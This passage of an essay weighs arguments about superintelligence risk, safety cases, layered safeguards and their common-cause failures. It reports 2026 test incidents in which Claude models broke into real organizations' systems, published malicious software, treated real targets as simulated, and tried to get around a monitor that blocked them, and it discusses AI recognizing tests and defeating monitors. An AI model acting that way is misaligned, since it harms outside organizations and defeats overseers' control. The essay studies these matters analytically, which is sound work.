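- Rockets explode far more often than airplanes crash, because a rocket is under much greater stress and small faults are more likely to destroy it. Greater capability would similarly make small defects in an AI more dangerous.
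- A space probe has to work after launch. Engineers can send it corrections, but only if its antenna, its receiver and the code that installs corrections all work.
- Secure software has to withstand people who look for its flaws. An attacker may find a dozen harmless-looking bugs and combine them into a way in, and an AI that searches widely for ways to reach its goal can find loopholes in the same way.

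The space probe is the most important of these for the turbojet comparison. In 2024 engineers repaired the memory of Voyager 1 from about 15 billion miles away, because the probe could still receive their commands. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because two teams had used different units, and could not recover it. A superintelligence would be like Voyager if its makers could still correct it.

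Part of Soares's talk is dated, because he said that an AI system "is its source code", and nobody writes a modern language model's goals into it line by line. He also made an argument that applies to trained systems. Natural selection shaped people only to pass on their genes, yet they came to care about love, beauty and good food, and to use birth control. Training may similarly produce a system whose goals match its developers' wishes during training but depart from them once it has more options. The analogy rests on a single case, and AI developers can inspect and retrain their models in ways that evolution couldn't. Still, it shows that rewarding the right behavior doesn't guarantee the right goals.

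In 2017 Soares said that these problems didn't mean humanity was doomed, and asked people to start work early. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky used many of the same comparisons in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book centers on the gap between "before" and "after" an AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone. Before that point, developers can test their methods and learn from mistakes. Afterwards the methods have to work the first time, in conditions that no earlier test could fully reproduce. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite nuclear reactors, where a reaction can grow faster than operators can respond, as it did at Chernobyl in 1986. They compare the present state of alignment to alchemy and conclude that everyone should stop trying to build AI this powerful.

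This conclusion depends on the gap being wide, though not on any god or forbidden act. If AI becomes more powerful in small steps, each system will be only slightly more dangerous than one people have already tested, and developers will get something closer to the long series of improvements that LeCun expects.

### Safety cases without a number

AI companies have begun to borrow the safety case, which other industries use to judge whether a system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. A good safety case states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a critic can identify the part that fails.

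OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue certain kinds of training on their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of AI capability brings unplanned complications.

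OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's four current layers of safeguards: alignment, isolation of the model from other systems, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company changes how much it relies on each layer as a model moves from research to use by staff and then to public release, with a safety review before each move. During research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly treats monitoring and access control as protection in case a model is misaligned.

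An aviation engineer would approve of parts of OpenAI's approach. OpenAI uses its own strongest models to look for ways out of the isolated environment. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if that system becomes unavailable. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to notice a problem and decide to give the order. After a research model reached the internet in September 2026, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days and added two independent barriers.

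AI safety standards lack a number for acceptable risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version of its rules on dangerous capabilities, requires the company to "sufficiently minimize" risks before it deploys a highly capable model. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, which leaves open how much risk is acceptable and to whom.

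Publishing a maximum acceptable failure rate wouldn't help much unless somebody could show that a system met it. Suppose the engineer at the imaginary company whose system escaped in 3 of 200 trials closes the old account, runs 200 more trials and sees no escapes. A standard rule of thumb gives the upper limit on the true escape rate, at 95% confidence, as 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so the rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials, and meeting aviation's standard of one in a billion would take 3 billion. These trials would count only if the system behaved the same way outside them, and a model that can recognize a test may behave differently.

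Aviation engineers also judge safety without running billions of test flights. They combine the known failure rates of parts with an understanding of how the parts fit together, then check the result against millions of real flights. AI developers understand much less about how their systems fit together, and they can't collect a record of how often superintelligences cause catastrophes.

AI companies therefore describe the risk in words instead of numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims. These include that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and that if a model did have it, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The second claim is weak for a last line of defense, so the argument has to depend mostly on the models being well-behaved or not very capable. The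 report lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks. Claude, Anthropic's own AI, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also raised its rating for one kind of chemical and biological risk, after finding that a gap in an automated filter had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Monitoring should lead to revisions like these, but without numbers, outsiders can't tell how much worse "low" is than "very low".

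In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed several of these arguments for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. But the reviewers attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

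A system that is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much harm becomes less safe each time its developers make it more capable, even if every safeguard works as well as before. That capability may already be arriving. METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, that catastrophic risk had been low in July. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had by then crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automating research.

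Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Cotra, who works on such investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims. She says companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more evidence first, then use it to build common standards.

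Engineers' procedure therefore fits AI reasonably well, since people can list hazards, add layers of protection, watch for failures and revise. But deciding whether a system is safe enough also requires a risk tolerance that outsiders know and evidence that the system meets it, and both are mostly missing for the worst outcomes.

### What engineers conclude about the six measures

Nobody in this debate opposes testing before release, but they expect different things from it. LeCun sees it as part of the ordinary cycle of building, finding faults and improving the design. Narayanan and Kapoor think that testing a model on its own reveals little about harms that depend on how people use it, so they also want checks wherever the model is used. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that tests can find faults in weak systems but deny that passing them shows a far stronger system is safe.

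Containment is OpenAI's main protection during research, and Narayanan and Kapoor favor similar controls, such as giving a system only the permissions it needs. Soares had a stricter rule in 2017, that you shouldn't run a program that would try to resist shutdown, even if you are sure the attempt would fail.

They disagree more about training AI to have good values. LeCun has proposed building goals and guardrails into the design of future systems. OpenAI relies more heavily on alignment once a model leaves the research stage. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such training useful but far from enough, for the reason the email example shows. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would solve most of the problem if anyone knew how to do it reliably.

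Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience first. LeCun has likewise argued that well-behaved AI systems will help defend people against harmful ones, and OpenAI offers vetted security experts more capable models than the public can use. Yudkowsky and Soares think no such defense would work against a superintelligence.

LeCun opposed the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no need for a general halt. OpenAI has paused its own work for short periods. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, links the pace of development to the strength of its safeguards. Aviation regulators took much the same approach when they grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash. American airlines couldn't fly passengers on it again until the FAA had approved the repairs, about twenty months later. That kind of pause ends when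 a set condition is met, whereas a two-year pause on AI might end with nothing fixed.

Of these engineers, only Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban. They propose that governments enforce it by forbidding anyone to keep more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

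## Which factual assumptions make a safeguard look sufficient or useless?

LeCun, Soares and the other engineers in this debate reason in much the same way, yet their advice ranges from steady improvement to a worldwide ban. Much of the difference comes from whether they accept four assumptions:

- Independence: if one safeguard fails, the others will probably still work.
- No opposition: the system won't work against its safeguards.
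- Repair: people can recover from a failure and learn from it.
- Tolerance: some risk of the worst outcome is acceptable.

Someone who accepts all four assumptions will find a stack of ordinary safeguards reassuring, while someone who rejects all four will think it useless, even if they agree on how well each safeguard did in tests. The word "god" fits more naturally with rejecting the assumptions and the word "machine" with accepting them, but the choice of word isn't evidence for either position.

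### What divides the experts

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the points where opposing arguments about AI diverge. They used language models to break down what guests said on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026 into conclusions and supporting premises. On existential risk, roughly the danger that AI destroys humanity, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. For each pair of opposing conclusions, they identified the root disagreements, the ones that don't depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers.

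Causal claims made up 40.1% of the root disagreements, and forecasts made up 25.7%. Present-day facts made up 19.0%, about half of what their share of the premises would predict. Value judgments made up 11.1%, also less than expected. The pessimists' most common argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people. Optimists tended to answer that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, or that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it.

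One of the pairs is LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative AI systems much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy says people would have no chance to try again if a failure caused extinction.

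Koçak and colleagues conclude that LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement isn't a clash of values, but the two men may also be applying different standards. LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. These could both be true, just as engineers can manage a bridge's risks without being able to guarantee that it will stand forever.

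The study covers one podcast, whose guests talk mostly about science and technology, so it may understate how much values matter elsewhere. Speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

Nielsen also thinks experts disagree mainly because they sincerely hold different assumptions. He thinks blaming self-interest is too glib, because many worried people have given up fortunes they could have made building AI, and skeptics want to stay alive as much as anyone. He adds that people need different amounts of evidence to be convinced. In the early twentieth century, the scientists Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether human emissions would warm the climate, because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began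 to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen thinks the study of superintelligence is still at the stage of simple models, so some people find the arguments compelling and others want direct proof. Waiting for direct proof is reasonable if the first failure will be small, but not if it will kill everyone.

### Independent layers and common causes

Suppose a company has three layers of safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time. (These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.) If the layers fail independently, all three will fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

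A common-cause failure happens when one cause defeats several safeguards at once, as when a burst engine disabled all three hydraulic systems on a DC-10. Suppose such a cause occurs with probability c = 0.05 and defeats every layer, and that otherwise the three layers fail independently, each with probability 0.1. The chance that all three fail is then c + (1 − c)(0.1)³ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051, which is about fifty times the risk without the common cause.

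| Number of layers | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

A fourth layer cuts the risk tenfold if the layers fail independently, but hardly changes it if they share a common cause of failure. In that case, when three layers have failed, the fourth also fails about 98% of the time. The company would do better to work on the common cause, because halving c would roughly halve the total risk.

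Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven ways of training AI to behave well with seven conditions that might make such training fail. Three of the methods fit easily into how companies already train models: people rate the model's answers, another AI rates them, or a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system. These three share almost all their weaknesses. For example, all could fail if a model learns early in training to pretend to have good goals, or if its good behavior doesn't carry over to new situations.

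Methods with fewer shared weaknesses tend to cost more money or reduce performance. Researchers call this a safety tax. One such proposal, "Scientist AI", would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own, but it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Dung and Mai are more hopeful about combining two methods with a lower safety tax. In the first, AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. In the second, engineers adjust the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Each method covers most of the other's weaknesses, if the two turn out to be compatible.

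The analysis is exploratory and theoretical. It shows which methods could fail for the same reason, but not how often they would. It also leaves out monitoring and safeguards outside the AI company, which may have different weaknesses. For instance, a hospital's paper procedures work equally well whether or not the model that attacked the hospital was pretending to be aligned.

Nielsen's worry about dangerous technologies also involves safeguards failing from a common cause. If a group builds a powerful model without safeguards, or removes them from somebody else's, it bypasses one company's testing, containment and training at once. Adding a fourth safeguard to that company's model would do nothing about this, but resilience might help regardless of which model the group used.

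*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, treats four ways humanity might survive as layers of protection: science never produces extremely powerful AI, humanity bans it, the AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy people, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. It falls to 1 in 10,000 if each layer has a 90% chance of working, and rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance.

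The condition "when the earlier ones have failed" can greatly change the estimate. Someone might give detecting and disabling dangerous AI a 50% chance of success in general. But if every attempt to give AI good goals has failed, AI is probably harder to understand than people hoped, so dangerous systems will probably be harder to detect too. Using the 50% figure in that case would make humanity look safer than it is.

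### A system that works against its safeguards

Suppose a monitor misses 10% of the harmful actions an AI might take. If the AI acts without regard to the monitor, just as a hydraulic pump doesn't choose when to fail, the monitor will catch nine harmful actions out of ten. But if the AI can tell which actions the monitor misses, it can take only those. The monitor will then catch none, and the 10% figure from ordinary tests will be of almost no use for predicting how well it works.

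An AI that works against its safeguards can also make several of them fail together, since it can look for a way past every one before it acts. For example, if it recognizes safety tests, it can pass them and so avoid the retraining that failing would have triggered.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues argue that extremely powerful AI will probably come into conflict with people, because resources are scarce and people intend to control AI. Conflict would still be likely if one AI ignored people, because developers would keep trying to build one they could use. Svarc (2025) replies in *Defending Alignment* that they haven't substantiated their claim that this conflict would be destructive. People with different goals often trade or compromise, and an AI might do the same. But the safety of a compromise depends on whether the AI would keep to it once it no longer needed people.

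Opposition also comes in degrees. A system may bypass whatever blocks its task without planning to deceive anyone, and safeguards that stop this may still fail against a system that plans ahead. Engineers can partly allow for this by having skilled people and other AI systems attack the safeguards during testing, but these tests don't show how the safeguards would perform against a much more capable attacker.

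### Failures that people can and can't repair

Suppose a company's safeguards together fail on average once in 1,000 uses. The chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

A safeguard that fails about once in 1,000 uses may be worth having if its failures are repairable. If engineers learn enough from each failure to halve the failure rate, the rate will be about one in a million after ten failures. If the first failure is ruinous, they can't make those improvements. To keep the chance of ruin over 1,000 uses below 1%, the safeguard would need a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 from the start.

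LeCun's comparison with turbojets assumes that failures can be repaired. Nielsen agrees that people usually allow a new technology and deal with problems as they arise, and that this has worked for thousands of innovations. It worked for the hole in the ozone layer, which governments dealt with through the Montreal Protocol, and he expects it to work for AI in the short term. But the approach requires institutions to adapt as fast as the danger grows. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", told President Truman the atomic bomb would never go off.

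LeCun expects gradual progress, which would make failures easier to repair. But people would still have to notice each failure, identify its cause and be willing to pay for the repair before a stronger system arrives.

### How much risk is tolerable

People who agree on the annual risk can disagree about whether it is tolerable because they have different time spans in mind. Suppose safeguards reduce the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 a year. The total risk is then about 0.8% over 80 years and about 26% over 3,000 years. *AI Survival Stories* considers a period of a few thousand years, which is partly why it requires nearly perfect safety. These totals assume a constant annual risk. Safeguards may improve over that time, though Cappelen and colleagues expect the danger to grow as AI becomes more capable.

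A person with zero tolerance for risk would reject any safeguards that leave some risk. They would reject even safeguards that cut the risk from one in a thousand to one in a billion, although that reduction would prevent a great deal of expected harm.

Zero tolerance is hard to apply consistently to outcomes. A pause or a ban also leaves some risk, because somebody may break it and because AI might have helped prevent some other disaster. A rule against any option that carries a chance of extinction would therefore exclude every option. Zero tolerance makes more sense as a rule about one's own conduct, since a person can follow it fully by refusing to help build superintelligence. That is a moral stance, which need not depend on estimates of failure rates.

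When evidence is scarce, the burden of proof also matters. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) observes that debates about existential risk usually start by assuming that humanity will survive, so people who are worried have to prove the danger. *AI Survival Stories* instead asks optimists to explain how humanity will survive. Since neither side can prove much about superintelligence, each can conclude that the other has failed to make its case.

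### Could a safeguard make the eventual failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI Safety* that under certain assumptions safeguards do harm rather than merely fail. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. A responsible onlooker would refuse, because a fall from four feet would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her.

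The argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will eventually suffer a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures are likely to postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

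Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that people shouldn't try to make AI safer. Since this conclusion is highly implausible, they treat the argument as a puzzle and ask the reader which premise to give up. The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, doesn't help the instruments become more dangerous.

The obvious premise to reject is the first, that failure is certain, but rejecting it may not be enough. Suppose that without a safeguard AI is sure to fail when it can kill 10,000 people, and that with the safeguard any failure will come later, when AI can kill a million. If the safeguard gives people a 50% chance of avoiding failure altogether, it raises the expected number of deaths from 10,000 to 500,000. It saves lives only if it reduces the chance of failure below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can improve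 that much, because they all depend at some point on fallible people or devices, and because each step towards perfection is harder than the last.

The third premise is weaker because it fits only safeguards that make AI easier to sell and so speed up its development. Nielsen's example is training on human ratings, which made ChatGPT much more polite. That contributed to its success and helped start a race to build more powerful systems. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong. But a test that leads a company not to release a model, or a pause that keeps anyone from training a stronger one, slows development.

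The argument also concentrates on the first failure rather than the total harm, which is what matters. In an example Cappelen and colleagues consider, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much bigger, but you should obviously still save it. They reply that AI may be different, because losing the village might lead people to protect the town. This reply again relies on the assumption of repair, because it requires people to learn from a disaster.

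*AI Survival Stories* makes a milder version of the argument. In its example, a safeguard stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody feels the need to ban further development. In 2040, a stronger AI gets past the same safeguard and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that safety researchers put more effort into making sure that accidents and near accidents lead to a ban on dangerous research, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

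If people can learn from near accidents, they don't have to lose a city first. OpenAI's eleven-day halt was far short of a ban, but it shows that companies sometimes respond to failures much less serious than one that kills 10,000 people.

### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organizations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test).

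Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and revised that judgment. The misconfiguration was still the immediate cause, but the company now said the models had also behaved badly, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and pursuing their task recklessly. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when the main evidence was what they had written.

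In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers then reran parts of the test with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it otherwise behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

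People can cite these incidents in support of any of the three framings. An engineer can say that somebody should have checked the connection, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four. Someone who fears that AI is slipping out of human control can point out that one of the incidents went unnoticed for about seven months. But the models didn't need godlike powers for the first three break-ins, which relied on basic techniques and weaknesses such as poor passwords. Someone making a moral argument can object that the organizations never agreed to take part in the test, which would be true even if nothing had been damaged.

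The connection alone is not to blame. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model also took unauthorized actions in that test, where no misconfiguration could explain them.

The incidents also show how one cause can defeat several layers of protection. Testers wrongly believed the models were isolated, so running them without the usual filters seemed safe, and real-time monitoring seemed less necessary. The same belief led them to tell the models there was no internet access, which gave the models a reason to treat real targets as fake.

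Anthropic later found another common cause when it checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, itself a Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it treated everything as simulated, based on Mythos 5's written reasoning. When researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. So the bad reasoning that led to the harm could also have kept the monitor from flagging it.

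That monitor would have caught the other two incidents in the first report. Another monitor, which blocks dangerous actions before they happen, would have stopped Mythos 5 but mostly failed in one of the other two incidents. Together they would have covered all three, which is some evidence that they fail independently, but three incidents are too few to show how independent they are.

The evidence on whether AI systems oppose their safeguards is mixed. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or escape oversight, and no goal beyond the assigned task. But in reruns, Mythos 5 often tried to get around a monitor that had blocked it, though only in fairly simple ways. Like Soares's enchanted broom, it treated the safeguard as an obstacle to its task. A safeguard that stops these attempts may not stop a system that plans to defeat it.

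These failures were repairable, though people were slow to notice them. The first two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected the break-ins, and the company's first search of its own records missed the fourth incident. Anthropic has since added monitors that can stop a test and changed how it trains its models. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the 30% is hard to interpret.

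The company also traced part of the problem to its decision not to give up some usability for safety. It had left some exercises out of Mythos 5's final training, including ones that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. Weak evidence suggested that these exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

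Whether the repairs are adequate depends on how much risk a person will tolerate. Six of the 141,006 test runs in the company's first review involved a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. A manager who expects the next failure to be repairable too might accept that rate while working to lower it. Someone who expects a later model to do irreparable harm would want testing to stop until the rate was far lower, because even this rate produced several break-ins within months. A person who tolerates no risk wouldn't be satisfied even by the best result Anthropic reports, a set of simulations in which Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape its test environment, because a finite number of clean runs can't show that the risk is zero.

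## Is it a good objection to say that fear of AI is a religion?

Someone who wouldn't be satisfied by any number of clean test runs can sound more like a believer than an engineer. Critics often call the fear of superintelligence a religion, but they mean different things by it. Some mean that the fear resembles a religion, and others that earlier predictions of the end of the world all failed. Others complain that nobody can test the claims, or that the people who make them are promoting a worldview instead of giving an argument.

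### Resemblance to religion

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compares warnings about AI in detail with stories about the end of the world, which tend to have six stages: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a moment when humanity might perish, a rescue and a paradise. In the AI version, people have flawed bodies, technology promises to free them, automation takes their jobs, and a misaligned superintelligence threatens to kill everyone. Then a few brilliant researchers solve alignment, and those who can afford it live forever as software. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

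The story is recognizable, but few people believe all of it. The idea of immortal minds comes from optimists such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The pessimists Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so in their version no one is saved. Yudkowsky does still hope for something like a paradise. He thinks an aligned superintelligence could help humanity settle another solar system before the sun dies, according to Samuel (2025) in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*.

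Critics also call optimism about AI a religion. In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Kahn (2026) calls Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 a religious vision rather than an economic forecast. If resembling a religion counted against a belief, it would count against predictions of benefit as well as predictions of harm, and nobody would be closer to knowing which to expect.

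Some true warnings also fit Thelot's pattern. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland correctly warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases, and the layer is now slowly recovering. The story has a guilty present, prophets, a growing danger, a late rescue and a recovery.

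A religious origin doesn't make a belief false, either. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it seemed religious to him. In 1965 two radio astronomers reported faint radiation left over from the early universe, and this finding persuaded most of their colleagues that Lemaître had been broadly right.

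The resemblance to religion is still a reason to check for bias, because people may find a story convincing when its shape is familiar. Religion News Service points out that speculating about the end of the world can reassure believers, who feel they are on the side of whoever has the power to cause it. The idea that the world will go on much as before is reassuring too. One way to check for bias is to see whether an argument holds up without the story. Carlsmith's argument about indifferent AI holds up fairly well because it depends on goals and resources, but the expectation that a superintelligence would hold grudges does not.

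### Failed predictions

Thelot also cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions that the end of the world was near. None has come true, so the next one seems unlikely to. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a chance from a record by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. After 200 failures and no successes, it gives the next prediction a 1 in 202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5%. This figure is crude, but no regulator would let anyone switch on a machine that had a 0.5% chance of killing everybody.

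The calculation also treats all the predictions alike. Most of those on the list came from religion, and someone's misreading of scripture is almost no evidence about whether a machine will resist being switched off. Some predictions had both religious and secular grounds. Isaac Barnes May, in Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025), recalls that the evangelist Billy Graham predicted in 1951 that the world would end within two years. Graham was wrong about the date, but nuclear weapons were a real threat, and May considers the prediction reasonable speculation for the Cold War, though Graham's faith also influenced it.

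Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes a secular fear of apocalypse. Right after the First World War, nearly every Western thinker began to worry that war with ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilization. War hasn't done so, but the Second World War killed far more people than the first and ended after two atomic bombs were dropped. Anyone who had dismissed the worry as hysteria in 1920 would have been badly prepared for that war.

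The record of human extinction predictions can also contain only failures, because nobody would be alive to record a success. Suppose humanity has lived through 20 moments when it had a 10% chance of dying out. We would look back on 20 failed predictions, just as we would if there had never been any danger. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the record as evidence. Humanity would survive all 20 moments only about 12% of the time, so some would argue that our being here suggests the danger was low. This problem doesn't excuse failed predictions of lesser disasters. If someone warns that AI will kill a million people by a certain date, people will be alive to record whether it did.

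It would be fairer to look at the record of AI forecasters, which isn't good either. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) discusses a more recent forecast, *AI 2027*. Its co-author Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker notes that the forecast's most likely year, 2027, was about six weeks away when he wrote. That was the year given for superhuman AI, and in the passage he quotes, the AI kills people in mid-2030. If nothing remarkable happens in 2027, that will count against the forecast's estimate of how fast AI is improving, but it will be much weaker evidence about whether a misaligned superintelligence would be deadly.

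### Claims that nobody can test

A dated forecast can be tested because it can fail. Critics who say that fear of AI has a record of failed forecasts, and also that it makes no testable predictions, therefore need to direct the two complaints at different claims.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the second complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, and their critics tell them that this will destroy the world. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* calls the book's method closer to theology than to science because Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, explain themselves through parables, and allow only two outcomes, alignment or extinction. This charge goes beyond saying that the book is wrong, since belief in a flat Earth is wrong without being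 theological.

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares lack evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution to argue that training will give AI motives alien to ours. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can shape a brain only through genes, which hold far less information than the brain itself, whereas training adjusts every connection in a model directly. They think training is more like upbringing. If a child grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest, you can safely predict that the child will condemn it too. That prediction works partly because the child starts with human instincts, though human writing gives a model trained on it something of a substitute.

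Barnett and colleagues also point out that the book's examples of alien behavior by AI, such as blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitism, are all very human. That isn't much comfort. As one reader replied beneath the essay, a superintelligent human would also be dangerous, because other people wouldn't share that person's preferences.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that you could be just as suspicious of anybody. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be plotting to poison everyone, but you would be silly to think so without specific evidence. The example is persuasive because people have a lot of experience with coworkers, who almost never poison anyone, but nobody has any experience with superintelligences. Still, if friendly behavior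 is such weak evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares should say what would be stronger evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares's theory combines several claims. People can test some of them on current models, including the claims that training leaves models with habits their developers didn't want and that models will treat safeguards as obstacles. Anthropic's 2026 reruns of its test incidents provide evidence about both. Mythos 5 tried to get around a monitor, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Barnett and colleagues would expect the newer models' better behavior, because they think people make AI safe by finding faults and fixing them in the next version.

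Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence with bad goals would defeat humanity, so it is hard to justify great confidence in the claim, though it might be true. Samuel reports that Yudkowsky has put the odds that superintelligence would kill us all at 99.5%, and that Soares has put them above 95%. An estimate of 99.5% allows only a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong, and few ways of reasoning about new technology are that reliable.

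The optimistic claim is no easier to test. Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models became much more obedent between GPT-1 and GPT-5, but none of those models could have resisted much. They expect a period in which AI systems are roughly as powerful as Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. If that period is long enough, people will learn a lot about which side is right.

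### Worldviews and unstated assumptions

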